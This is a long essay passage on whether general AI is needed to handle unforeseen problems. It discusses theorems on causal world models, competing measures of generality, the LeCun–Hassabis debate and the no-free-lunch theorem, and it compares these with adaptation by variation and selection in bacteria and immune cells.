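Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that any system that does well under a large enough set of changes must have learned a model of what causes what in its domain, not just correlations. Suppose a hospital's records show that infected patients tend to have a fever. The records fit both the idea that infection causes fever and the idea that fever causes infection, and either idea is enough to predict one from the other. But if every patient then takes a drug that lowers fever, a doctor who thinks fever causes infection will wrongly conclude that the drug has cured the infections.

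In the theorem, an agent makes a decision in an environment of linked variables. A distribution shift is an intervention that changes some of them, as the drug changes temperature, or a random mixture of such interventions. The agent's regret, δ, is how far its expected result falls short of the best possible. If δ is zero for all such shifts, then for almost all decision problems of this kind, the agent's decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects its success. If δ is small, the reconstruction is approximate, and its errors grow in proportion to δ. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to work out good decisions under the shifts.

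The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. In a simplified example, treating an infected patient gains 1 point, treating a healthy one loses 1 point, and not treating scores 0. Let p be the share of patients who are infected. An experimenter cures a random share q of patients beforehand and tells the doctor what q is. The share still infected is p(1 − q), so a good doctor treats everyone as long as this is more than one half. If the doctor switches to treating nobody when q reaches 1/4, then p × 3/4 = 1/2, so we can tell from the doctor's decisions alone that p is 2/3. We can use other interventions to find further probabilities and the directions of cause and effect.

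The theorem has limits that matter for unknown unknowns. It assumes that the agent is told what has changed, although Richens and Everitt point out that unannounced changes are harder, so handling them takes at least as much knowledge. It also assumes that the agent's decisions don't affect the environment, which rules out most driving, though they expect that the result can be extended. Most importantly, it only considers changes to existing variables. A causal model can help when familiar things behave in new ways, but the theorem gives no guarantee about entirely new things, such as a disease that has just appeared.

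A follow-up by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, looked at new goals in an unchanging environment. Here a world model is an estimate of the probability P of each possible next state after each action. They considered agents that can pursue any sequence of up to n subgoals, with a chance of success at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Such an agent's decisions must contain a world model whose errors are no larger than

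√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a perfect agent and an event with probability 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 when n is 51 and 0.05 when n is 201. For an event with probability 0.001, the limit when n is 51 is about 0.006, or six times the probability itself, so the theorem allows a highly capable agent to treat such a rare event as impossible. An agent that only pursues immediate results need not have a world model at all.

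This result assumes that the agent can observe the whole environment, a restriction that *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes. Richens and colleagues compare the result with the 2024 theorem and conclude that adapting to a new environment takes strictly more knowledge than handling new goals in the same environment. An agent might achieve every goal in a hospital as it is now and still make bad decisions once a new drug breaks the link between fever and infection.

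### Specialised systems need not be fixed

The systems in these cases failed because their rules stayed the same when conditions changed, or because they had no causal model of their domain. A specialised system need not have either weakness. The 2024 theorem concerns one kind of decision in one domain, so a medical program could have the causal model the theorem requires without any model of chess or traffic. And people can update a specialised system. Dietterich suggests collecting examples and retraining when a classifier encounters a new category. A general system's rules can also stay the same, if nobody changes them after putting it to use.

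Some specialised systems also cope better because they have several methods to choose from. SATzilla, a program that solves a certain class of logic problems, examines each problem and picks one of seven solving methods. In a test that Dietterich describes, it solved 92% of the problems within the time limit, against 80% for the best single method. Unlike the insect program, SATzilla can check whether a solution is correct.

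Supporters of premise 2 can reply that someone has to notice the failure, work out the cause and collect the new data. Dietterich agrees that at present only humans detect and compensate for such disturbances, and he recommends keeping the whole design process "on standby" so that it can restart when needed. On this view, a specialised system gets much of its adaptability from the general intelligence of the people who maintain it. Premise 2 may then be true of many machines on their own but false if their maintainers count as part of the system. Maintainers also take time to respond. Waymo announced its update three days after the power cut, too late to help the fire engine.

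## Whether adaptability and generality are the same property

Premise 3 is that a general system can handle many of the problems nobody has listed. A common objection is that this ability comes from adaptability rather than generality. *Is There a Sound Argument for Generality in AI?*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, argues that anyone who wants a system that can respond to unknown unknowns really wants adaptability, and values generality only as a way of getting it. It adds that we have no reason to assume that more general systems are more adaptable, since bacteria are among the most adaptable living things but are not general.

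In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon asks Socrates to show that justice is good in itself, apart from its rewards. The post's author borrows this challenge to ask whether anyone can show the same for generality, and finds that nobody seems to have tried. In the author's view, the usual reasons for wanting AGI are reasons for wanting particular capabilities, such as mathematical reasoning, adaptability, or the transfer of learning from one task to another.

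### Generality as a means

In the unknown-unknowns argument, generality matters only as a means to adaptability. A means can still be necessary, so pointing this out doesn't settle the dispute over premise 4. To show that generality is dispensable, a critic has to name something else that would provide the same adaptability.

The author accepts some of this, concluding that the lack of an argument for generality in itself is a reason to be honest about the motives for building AGI, not a reason to stop. One motive the author lists comes close to the unknown-unknowns argument, namely that people want capabilities they don't yet know how to build and expect a general system to supply them because it is general.

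The post also counts adaptability as a specific capability, alongside mathematical reasoning, which is hard to accept. Chollet distinguishes skills, which are for particular tasks, from abilities, which let a system acquire skills across a range of tasks, including some its developers did not know about. Similarly, a school that teaches students how to learn any subject is not teaching one more subject alongside French and chemistry. Listing "adaptability in any domain" as a specific capability therefore includes generality under another name.

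### The subtraction test

The author proposes a "subtraction test". If we had every specific capability that AGI promises, perhaps in separate narrow models, but without generality, would we lose anything of value?

For problems we can already list, such as known diseases, we might not want generality. The test shows that many of the benefits people expect from AGI are no reason to want generality.

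For unlisted problems, the answer depends on what "every" means. If it means every capability that people can name today, a set of machines could seem complete and still have a gap. Ord's scientists of 1930, given the same test, could have asked for one machine to forecast the weather and another to design aeroplanes. They would not have asked for one to spot dangerous sequences in orders for synthetic DNA, because nobody yet knew that genes were made of DNA.

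Alternatively, "every" could include whatever a general system could do about problems nobody has thought of. Then some of the narrow models must be for those problems, and nobody could have known to build them. People who had all these models might not miss a general system, but the test requires us to assume that someone has already solved the problem of knowing which models to build.

### Breadth, adaptability and scope

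The post compares two hypothetical systems. System A has 1,000 specific skills and cannot transfer any of them to a new task. System B has 100 skills and can extend them only to domains slightly different from the ones it learned in. The author thinks System B's generality is powerful if it can chain these extensions, using one domain to master a slightly different one, and that one to master another further away. Otherwise, System A's breadth may be worth more.

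We can put invented numbers on this. Suppose each of System B's skills lets it master r new ones on average, each of those lets it master another r, and so on. After m steps it has

100(1 + r + r² + … + rᵐ) skills.

If r is 3, System B has 1,300 skills after two steps, more than System A has. If r is less than 1, because most attempts at transfer fail, the total never exceeds 100/(1 − r). With r at 0.5, for example, the limit is 200 skills. System B overtakes System A only if r is greater than 0.9, and r must be higher than that if different chains lead to the same skills.

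But, as with the options on Kreps's menus, the number of skills a system has is a poor guide to how well it copes with surprises. System A's skills are for tasks that somebody listed, so it can deal with an unlisted problem only if one of those skills happens to fit. System B may solve some unlisted problems close to what it knows, even if it can't form chains. The author suggests that if chains fail, people actually value having enough breadth. That is plausible for listed problems, but much less so for unlisted ones.

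Breadth and adaptability can come apart in more familiar cases too:

| | Little adaptability | High adaptability |
|---|---|---|
| Few tasks | Deep Blue | A newborn child; an octopus's camouflage |
| Many tasks | A phone with two hundred apps | An experienced ship's doctor |

Octopus camouflage is Chollet's example of highly adaptable behaviour that people don't think of as intelligent. It is in the same cell as the newborn child, but it adapts across a much narrower range. The child can go on to learn chess, nursing and Portuguese. The camouflage can match a reef that the octopus has never seen, but it can only change the animal's appearance.

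The definition of a general system counts the tasks it can learn to do as well as those it can already do, so a system that adapts well over a wide enough scope is general, even if it can do little at first. The post partly concedes this in a footnote, which says there may be a good argument to develop if adaptability is part of generality and not just an effect of it. If "generality" meant only the breadth of what a system can already do, a phone would be more general than a baby, and the critics would be right that generality differs from adaptability.

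The objection still works against anyone who assumes the scope must be wide. Suppose surprises are spread evenly over 50 domains. A system that adapts perfectly within one domain covers only 2% of them, while a general system that solves half of all surprises covers 50%. But if 60% of surprises were new infectious diseases, a system that adapted perfectly to new diseases and nothing else would cover 60%, more than the general system. The argument for generality therefore depends on surprises coming from many domains. The dangers missing from the 1930 list came from nuclear physics, computing, genetics and the burning of fossil fuels, which is some evidence that surprises do.

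### Three ways to measure generality

Researchers have proposed several measures of general intelligence, and they differ over whether a system has to learn anything to score well.

In 2007 the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter reduced about 70 existing definitions of intelligence to one, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for it is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every computable environment μ.

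Here π is the agent and V(π, μ) is its expected total reward in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments get more weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment.

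The formula counts an agent's results, whether the agent learned to achieve them or its makers built them in. Suppose there are four environments with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A fixed program with perfect answers for the two simplest environments and none for the others scores 0.75. An agent that starts with no answers but learns well enough to earn 0.7 in every environment scores 0.70. The fixed program scores higher, although only the learner is useful in the two more complicated environments.

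Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, uses this kind of average to reach a conclusion he calls "somewhat controversial". Machines could already translate between hundreds of languages, win most games and write poetry. He argues that an agent combining all these skills would outperform any single person on average across all possible problems, though perhaps not humanity as a whole. The agent he describes need not be able to learn anything further, so an average on which it outperforms any person mostly reflects breadth.

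Chollet's measure gives credit for learning. He defines a system's intelligence as the efficiency with which it acquires skills over a stated scope of tasks, taking into account what it already knew, how much it practised, and how different the test was from the practice. In outline, the credit for reaching a given level of skill at one task is

generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience).

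Suppose two systems with no relevant built-in knowledge reach the same skill at a new card game. If one needed 20 practice games and the other needed 2,000, the first gets about 100 times as much credit. A system whose makers built in the skill gets very little credit.

Chollet separates the system that learns from the program it produces. When engineers train a neural network to play a game, the training procedure is the "intelligent system" and the finished network is a "skill program", which stays fixed while they test it. The skill program can play very well without being able to cope with much change. Chollet's example is OpenAI Five, which played a restricted version of the video game Dota 2 with 16 of its more than 100 characters. After 45,000 years' worth of practice, it beat top human players. Within days of its release to the public, players who were not champions found strategies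 that reliably beat it.

Chollet also arranges systems by how far they can generalise:

- A noughts-and-crosses program that has checked every position does not generalise at all, because nothing in the game can be new to it.
- Local generalisation means handling new examples of a known task, such as telling cats from dogs in new photographs.
- Broad generalisation means handling a whole category of related tasks, including situations that the developers could not have foreseen, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen.
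- Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with earlier ones.

He describes local generalisation as adaptation to known unknowns, and broad and extreme generalisation as adaptation to unknown unknowns. He uses "generality" for extreme generalisation over the range of tasks people deal with. On these definitions, every general system is adaptable, but an adaptable system need not be general. For example, a car that could deal with anything that happened on any road could adapt to unknown unknowns without being general. This helps critics of premise 4, because each domain could in principle have its own system for dealing with surprises.

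Chollet cares most about situations that are new to both the system and its developers. A test with a hundred tasks can still fail to measure how a system handles such situations if the developers know the tasks in advance, because they can prepare the system for each one. His test, ARC, therefore uses puzzles that neither the system nor its developers should have seen.

*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021), by José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, separates generality from capability. It measures both using the share of tasks that an agent solves at each level of difficulty. Capability depends on how much the agent solves in total. Generality is high if the agent solves nearly everything up to some level and little beyond it, and low if its successes and failures are scattered across the levels.

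Suppose a test has six levels with four tasks in each. One agent solves all 12 tasks in the three easiest levels and none of the harder ones. Another solves two tasks in every level. They are equally capable, but the first is far more general. The second can solve some hard tasks, but its users can't count on it to solve the easy ones. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found that capability and generality also differ in practice, as some very specialised agents were highly capable.

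A thousand-skill machine that cannot learn would score very differently on the three measures:

| Measure | What earns a high score | The machine with a thousand fixed skills |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Rewards in many environments, especially simple ones | High if its skills cover the environments with the most weight |
| Chollet | Learning new tasks from little knowledge and practice | Low, since its makers supplied the skills |
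| Hernández-Orallo and colleagues | Solving nearly every task up to some difficulty | High if its skills cover nearly all the easier tasks |

Showing that a machine is very general on the first or third measure therefore doesn't show that it will adapt to anything. Premise 3 requires something closer to Chollet's measure. Even that measure needs a stated scope, and nobody can define the scope by listing problems that nobody has foreseen. Chollet uses the range of human experience instead, which is reasonable if most surprises are of kinds that people could at least recognise as problems.

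Uneven performance makes both properties harder to judge. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that we should expect even the most capable AI systems to fail sometimes at seemingly obvious tasks. Such failures don't prove that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, nor does an excellent IQ test result prove that it has broad abilities beyond the test. A machine could therefore learn quickly in most domains and still get a low generality score from Hernández-Orallo's method because it failed some easy tasks. Both its fast learning and its failures on easy tasks would matter to someone relying on it in an emergency.

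### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind argued publicly about the meaning of "general". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, denied on a podcast that general intelligence exists. He argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and that we only think of ourselves as general. He gave the example of chess, which he said people play badly compared with machines because they don't have enough memory to explore the tree of possible moves.

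LeCun had held this view for years. In a 2019 example that Yampolskiy quotes, LeCun imagined cutting someone's optic nerve and inserting a device that shuffles its million or so fibres in a fixed but random way. All the information would still reach the brain. But LeCun thought the person would never learn to see as well as other people, even if the operation took place in infancy, because the visual cortex has connections suited to images in which neighbouring points tend to be related.

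The example shows how small a share of possible tasks any brain is suited to. Three on-or-off inputs can form 8 patterns, and there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for answering yes or no to each pattern. With ten inputs, the number of rules has 309 digits. With a million inputs, nearly all of the rules would look random to people, and nobody could learn them.

Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he argued that, in theory, a general system's architecture can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and AI foundation models both come close to this. His comparison was with a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation if it never runs out of time or memory.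 He also found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

LeCun and his co-authors set out their case at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, February 2026). They argue that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they doubt is obvious, it can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems in the time and memory it has. They want researchers to replace AGI as a goal with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", or SAI, which could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and to perform useful tasks that humans cannot. They would measure SAI by how quickly it learns new tasks.

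Goldfeder and colleagues object to existing definitions of AGI on three grounds. Some are not feasible because they require high performance in every computable environment. Others are inconsistent because they use the word "general" but cover only what humans can do or what earns money. The rest are impossible to assess because they require an endless list of tests. They put Chollet's definition in the inconsistent group, even though they say it is the closest to theirs. They disagree with him about the word "general" and about using humans as the benchmark.

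An SAI is general by the definition used here, since it can learn any task humans can do and others besides. Premise 3 would therefore lose nothing if "SAI" replaced "general system", so the paper is not an objection to it. The paper does object to judging progress by breadth, as does the LessWrong post.

The definition of SAI has two weaknesses as an answer to surprises. One is that it includes tasks outside the human range only if they have utility, and Goldfeder and colleagues leave utility for others to define. People may not know which tasks are useful until an unforeseen problem arrives. In 1930 the chemistry of uranium had few practical uses, but within fifteen years it was a military priority.

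The other weakness is that learning speed alone doesn't measure the range of tasks a system can learn. Suppose one system masters any new task in five fields within a day but can't learn anything else, while another takes a week per task but can learn any task in 50 fields. If we time only the tasks each one masters, the narrower system looks seven times better. Goldfeder and colleagues say adaptability includes that range, but they leave it out of their metric.

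Hassabis's definition has the opposite problem. "Anything computable given enough time" covers an enormous scope but puts no limit on how slowly the system may learn. A clerk with a rulebook and endless paper would meet the same standard. As Deutsch noted, we survive a problem only if we create the relevant knowledge in time. Hassabis's remark about the 747 supports premise 3 better because it concerns what people have done with the time and memory they had.

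Chollet makes a similar observation about human bodies, which evolved for something like running on the East African savannah. People have used them to climb Everest and swim the Channel, but would die almost anywhere else in the universe. He thinks that minds, too, can handle tasks far beyond those that shaped them but are useless for most conceivable tasks. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map. When asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest possible rules, always going to the farthest remaining point.

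Yampolskiy concludes from such limits that humans are not general at all, since a truly general agent could learn anything that any other agent could learn. He lists tasks that narrow AI systems can do but that he believes no unaided person could learn to do efficiently, such as working out a password from the sound of typing. His standard for generality is much stricter than premise 3 requires. If people can learn to deal with most of the surprises that affect them, it matters little that they can't decode typing sounds. His examples do suggest that some problems may be beyond human learning, which would be a reason to want machines with a different scope from ours.

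People can also extend their scope with tools. *General Intelligence Is Not an Illusion* (2025), a reply to LeCun, distinguishes being competent at everything, which is impossible for any limited agent, from being able to acquire competence. On this view, people exceed their inborn abilities by moving some of their thinking into external formal systems. Few people can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, but anyone who has learned long multiplication can do it on paper. Chollet agrees that such aids, and groups of people working over time, increase generality, but he considers the increase incremental and the result still very different from universality. Yampolskiy thinks that even people with simple calculators could not solve the problems on his list.

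### One system or many specialists

LeCun and his co-authors also make the practical claim that specialists outperform generalists. As they put it, the AI that folds our proteins should not be the one that folds our laundry. Training a model on several tasks can help if the tasks share a common structure, but can make it worse if they compete for the model's capacity. Planning problems also become intractable very quickly in the worst case, so there is no reason to expect a system that has to plan in any environment to be efficient. A specialist can avoid many of the hardest cases by handling a narrower range of problems.

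If this is right, it raises the cost C of general AI and lowers its performance on listed problems. But as the earlier worked example showed, a general system can still be the better choice despite doing somewhat worse on listed problems, if enough problems are unlisted. We can infer little from a specialist's advantage at protein folding about who will deal with a problem that has no specialist.

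The claim also leaves room for a general system made of specialists. Goldfeder and colleagues describe models that send each query to a specialised subset of their parameters, and count this as specialisation. They also recommend combining specialists into larger systems where necessary. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* suggests that even if a generalist would always be pitifully weak compared with specialists, someone could network specialists together or build a system that is very good at programming new ones. Only the system that programs new specialists would help with a problem that none of the existing ones fits. It would be general by the definition used here, even if everything it produced was narrow.

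### The no-free-lunch theorem

Critics of generality often cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved in several versions in the 1990s, including one for optimisation with William Macready (1997). It shows that no learning method does better than any other on unseen cases when results are averaged over every possible problem, with each weighted equally. The LessWrong post suggests that this may undermine the hope that AGI could solve all narrow problems. Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem to argue that truly universal AI is not feasible.

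A small case is enough to see why the theorem holds. Take three points, A, B and C, each of which has the label 0 or 1. A learner sees the labels of A and B and has to predict the label of C. There are eight possible ways to label the points. One learner predicts that C will have the same label as B, and another predicts the opposite:

| A | B | C | Predicts same as B | Predicts opposite of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
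| 0 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong |

Each is right in four of the eight possibilities, and so is any other learner, however sophisticated. Whatever labels a learner is given for A and B, exactly two of the eight possibilities fit them, one with C labelled 0 and one with C labelled 1. Its prediction for C is right in one and wrong in the other, so its average accuracy is always 50%.

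An AI agent can't escape the theorem by choosing between many algorithms, though Yampolskiy suggests it could. In the example, an agent that uses the labels of A and B to choose between the two learners in the table still makes one prediction for each pair of labels, so it too will be right half the time.

The theorem depends on giving every possible problem the same weight. Suppose neighbouring points tend to be alike, so that C has the same label as B three times out of four. A learner that predicts "same as B" is now right 75% of the time, and one that predicts the opposite is right 25% of the time. The points could be days labelled wet or dry, or patches of ground labelled as having iron ore or not, and the same learner could do well at both tasks without being designed for either. A learner can be good at many unrelated tasks if its assumptions match a structure the tasks share.

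Real tasks probably do have structure in common. Chollet points out that our universe, with its particular laws of physics, is itself a specialised environment, so the tasks that matter in it are nothing like an even sample of all possible tasks. Yampolskiy quotes a 2017 paper in which Lin and colleagues argue that physics favours exceptionally simple probability distributions that neural networks are well suited to model. One reason is locality, which means that things mostly affect what is near them. LeCun's shuffled optic nerve removes this kind of structure.

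Goldblum and colleagues (2023) argued in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* that real data tend to have short descriptions, unlike nearly all data sampled uniformly at random, and that neural networks have a matching bias toward simplicity. In their experiments, networks designed for images could compress data from seemingly unrelated domains, and even untrained language models with random weights tended to produce simple sequences. These results show that the assumptions built into a network can be useful well beyond the domain it was designed for, though not that one network will be the best at everything.

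*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* dismisses the theorem more quickly, arguing that we need systems that perform well in most environments, not all of them. That reply is correct only if "most" means most of the environments we are likely to meet, because the theorem is still a problem for performing well in most possible environments. Suppose a learner has to label 100 unseen points. Whatever method it uses, it will get 60 or more right under fewer than 3% of the possible labellings.

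Goldfeder and colleagues restate the theorem as a point about resources. They argue that if a system spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost none. This is a separate argument, because the theorem also applies to a learner with unlimited energy and computing power. It is a sound objection to mastering infinitely many unrelated tasks, but premise 3 only requires a system to solve many of the unlisted problems that actually arise. Tasks with a common structure also don't each need a separate share of the energy. Someone who has learned statistics can use it in both medicine and farming without learning it twice.

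The theorem does leave a worry for the unknown-unknowns argument. A general learner does well because its assumptions fit the problems it has met, and they may not fit an unlisted problem. If C started to differ from B three times out of four, the learner that predicts "same as B" would be right only 25% of the time, worse than a coin toss. It could recover by changing its assumption, but only after making enough errors to detect the change.

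How likely a system's past learning is to help with a surprise depends on the kind of surprise. A new virus obeys the same chemistry as the old ones, so what a system has learned about other viruses should still be useful. Past learning is less likely to help with a new kind of fraud, because the people behind it may have studied the assumptions built into the bank's system and chosen a method that violates them.

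## Adaptation by variation and selection: bacteria and immune cells

Critics of the unknown-unknowns argument use bacteria as an example of something highly adaptable that isn't general. Bacteria adapt as a population, through variation and selection. A single bacterium is not especially adaptable. It can switch some of its genes on and off, but that is often not enough to save it from a drug. In a population, the cells differ from one another, some of the differences happen to help, and the cells without them die or reproduce more slowly. Immune cells fight new diseases in a similar way.

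### Mutation, gene exchange and population size

A bacterium copies its DNA each time it divides and occasionally makes an error. Most of these mutations are useless or harmful, but a few alter the protein that a drug targets or help the cell pump the drug out.

Mutations arise whether or not a cell needs them. Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück showed this in 1943 by growing many separate cultures of bacteria and then exposing each to a virus. Most cultures had few or no survivors, but a handful had a great many because a mutation had happened early and the mutant had had time to multiply. If contact with the virus had caused resistance, the number of survivors should have been similar in every culture. *Historical contingency in the evolution of antibiotic resistance* describes tests on bacteria whose ancestors had gone 50,000 generations without antibiotics. Resistant mutants could also arise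 in those cultures as they grew, before the researchers spread the cells on plates containing the drug.

Whether a population survives a sudden dose therefore depends on whether it already contains a resistant cell. Suppose each of N cells has a small chance μ of being resistant. The chance that none of them is resistant is (1 − μ)ᴺ, which is very close to exp(−Nμ), so the chance of at least one resistant cell is

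1 − exp(−Nμ).

If μ is one in a billion, a population of a billion cells has a 63% chance of containing a resistant one. A population of ten thousand has a chance of about one in 100,000. The larger population would be far more adaptable even if the two were genetically identical. A species with ten thousand large animals has the same odds as the smaller population, and each new generation takes years.

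Bacteria can also pass genes to one another, sometimes across species, often on small rings of DNA called plasmids. A population with no resistant mutant may therefore acquire a working resistance gene from other bacteria. In effect, this makes N much larger than the population, because a useful mutation only has to arise once among all the bacteria that exchange genes with it.

Suppose a drug kills all but one of a billion cells. If the survivor's descendants double every half hour, there will be a billion of them after 15 hours. The population has adapted quickly, but almost every cell in the original population died. It is as if a billion drivers had moved from Lyon to London and only one had survived the first day. Whether bacteria are the most adaptable organisms depends on how much weight we give to those deaths.

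### The giant-plate experiment

In *Spatiotemporal microbial evolution on antibiotic landscapes*, Baym, Lieberman and colleagues (2016) filmed bacteria becoming resistant to an antibiotic. They filled a dish 120 cm long and 60 cm wide with bands of agar, a jelly on which bacteria grow. The outer bands contained no antibiotic, and the dose rose towards the middle to 3, 30, 300 and finally 3,000 times the amount that stops ordinary *E. coli* from growing. A softer layer on top let the bacteria swim.

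The bacteria spread through the drug-free bands and stopped at the first dose they couldn't tolerate. Then a mutant got through, and its descendants spread across the next band until they too stopped. With trimethoprim, the bacteria covered the strongest band in 10 days, and bacteria sampled from it could withstand 10,000 times the original limit. With ciprofloxacin, for which the strongest band had 20,000 times the original limit, they took 12 days and their resistance rose 100,000-fold.

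Chemists invented both drugs, so bacteria had no long history of evolving alongside them. Many of the mutations were in the gene for the protein that trimethoprim blocks. Others were in genes for general responses to stress, and three of the genes that mutated repeatedly had no established link to trimethoprim resistance. The bacteria therefore had several ways to adapt, some of which biologists might not have thought to list.

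Other researchers have found similar results with other drugs. In *Beta-lactamase dependent and independent evolutionary paths to high-level ampicillin resistance*, bacteria reached the highest dose of ampicillin within 9 days and became more than 400 times as resistant. In *Deciphering Common Genetic Pathways to Antibiotic Resistance in Escherichia coli*, they took 9 days with meropenem and 13 with gentamicin to reach a band with 1,000 times the normal limit. Those researchers found only changes to the bacteria's own chromosomes. Bacteria that can also exchange genes with other species may adapt faster.

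But when Baym and colleagues put a drug-free band directly beside the highest dose, the bacteria never adapted to that dose. They could adapt when one intermediate band was added, unless the dose in that band was itself too high.

A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose surviving the highest dose takes two mutations, each with a chance of one in a billion per cell. Among a billion cells, the chance that any has both is about one in a billion. If one mutation is enough to survive in a middle band, there is a 63% chance that at least one cell can enter it. Once that cell has a billion descendants, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them also has the second mutation, so the chance of getting through both steps is about 40%. A population that could adapt to a problem that builds up gradually may therefore fail if the same problem arrives at full strength.

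The most resistant mutants didn't always spread either, because selection favoured cells that were resistant enough and in the right place. Some cells behind the advancing front evolved more resistance than the cells at the front, but their neighbours had already used up the food around them and blocked their way. When Baym and colleagues moved some of these trapped mutants ahead of the front, the mutants grew where the cells at the front could not.

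The range of problems a species can adapt to is also limited. Bacteria live in ice, hot springs and the human gut, but no single species lives in all three. Hospitals have sterilised instruments with pressurised steam for more than a century, and the steam still kills the bacteria that cause disease.

### Dormant cells

Some bacteria survive an antibiotic without a resistance mutation because they are dormant. Many antibiotics attack processes, such as building cell walls, that a dormant cell has largely shut down. When the drug is gone, these cells start growing again, and their descendants are usually as vulnerable as the cells that died.

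Keeping some cells dormant is a form of bet-hedging, in which a population includes individuals that do badly now but would do well if conditions changed. This is wasteful in a constant environment, where a population grows fastest if all its cells are of the fastest-growing type, as *Stochastic gene expression in fluctuating environments* (Thattai and van Oudenaarden, 2004) points out.

Suppose instead that 90% of periods are good and 10% are bad. Active cells double in a good period and die in a bad one, while dormant cells just survive in both. At the start of each period, a share d of the cells becomes dormant at random. A good period multiplies the population by 2(1 − d) + d = 2 − d, and a bad one multiplies it by d. Over the long run, the average growth factor per period is

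(2 − d)^0.9 × d^0.1.

This is highest when 0.9/(2 − d) = 0.1/d, which gives d = 0.2. The population then grows by about 44% per period. Over nine good periods and one bad one, in any order, the results are:

| Share of cells dormant | Size of the population after ten periods |
|---|---|
| 0% | Extinct |
| 5% | 20 times as large |
| 20% | 40 times as large |
| 50% | 19 times as large |
| 100% | Unchanged |

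Having no dormant cells gives a population the largest expected size after one period. It grows by a factor of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on average, compared with 1.64 for a population with 20% dormant. But the first bad period permanently wipes out a population with no dormant cells.

The best share of dormant cells depends on how often bad periods come, and in this example it is twice their frequency. If bad periods become three times as common, a population that keeps 20% of its cells dormant will shrink by about half every ten periods, while one with 60% dormant would more than double. Laboratory *E. coli* can evolve to have more of these dormant survivors. The 2024 review *Laboratory Evolution of Antimicrobial Resistance in Bacteria to Develop Rational Treatment Strategies* reports that Van den Bergh and colleagues repeatedly dosed cultures with antibiotics and let them regrow. They obtained 40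 strains in which 1,000 to 10,000 times as many cells survived the drug as before.

Similarly, *Adaptive noise* argues that the rates at which cells switch between states reflect how often their ancestors met different environments. To that extent, bet-hedging prepares cells for familiar dangers that come at unpredictable times, which are closer to known unknowns than to unknown unknowns. But dormancy also protects against any new danger that a dormant cell can survive.

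The lecturer in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Survival in Fluctuating Environments* stresses that biologists can't assume all variety among genetically identical cells is bet-hedging. Some of it may just result from imprecise chemistry.

### Sensing or switching at random

Bacteria could avoid wasting cells on dormancy by responding only when they detect bad conditions. Kussell and Leibler (2005), in *Phenotypic Diversity, Population Growth, and Information in Fluctuating Environments*, compared this strategy with random switching in a mathematical model in which sensing slows growth. They found that random switching can be better when the environment rarely changes.

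The dormancy example shows why. Suppose cells could sense conditions perfectly, so that all of them grew in good periods and became dormant in bad ones, but maintaining the sensors reduced the population by a fixed percentage every period. If one period in ten is bad, sensing is better than the best random strategy as long as that reduction is less than about 23%. If only one in a hundred is bad, the reduction has to be less than about 5%, because it happens every period while the cells benefit from sensing much less often.

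Cells can also combine the two strategies. *Evolution of Stress Response in the Face of Unreliable Environmental Signals* cites a model in which cells that respond to an unreliable warning only some of the time do better than cells that switch without any warning.

A cell may have no sensor for a new kind of danger. Even an accurate heat sensor is useless against a poison. Random switching requires no information about the danger, so it can help even when there is no warning. A population that varies at random may therefore cope with a surprise better than one that responds intelligently to a fixed list of signals.

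### Immune cells

The human body also uses variation and selection, but the failures are cells rather than people. Its B cells, a type of white blood cell, carry receptors that can stick to particular molecules on a germ. The cells can later release copies of these receptors as antibodies, which block the germ or mark it for destruction.

Each developing B cell builds its own receptor gene by joining gene segments picked largely at random, so the body does not store a separate gene for every receptor. One of the receptor's two kinds of chain has about 40 × 25 × 6 = 6,000 possible combinations of segments, and the other has about 300, which makes roughly 1.8 million pairs. Random additions and deletions where the segments join raise the number of possible receptors to at least 100 billion. A person carries only some of these at any time.

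When a germ enters the body, a few of the body's hugely varied immune cells happen to have receptors that fit it. Those cells multiply, a process called clonal selection. If 100 cells fit and their number doubles twice a day, there will be about 1.6 million after a week. The first response to a new germ usually takes one to two weeks, partly because the cells need time to multiply.

The receptors also come to fit the germ better as the selected B cells divide. In a process called hypermutation, their receptor genes mutate about a million times faster than the rest of their DNA. Most of these mutations make the receptor worse or change nothing, but cells that bind the germ more tightly are more likely to survive and divide again. Some of the successful cells remain as memory cells, so a second response to the same germ takes only a few days. Vaccines produce memory cells without causing the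 disease.

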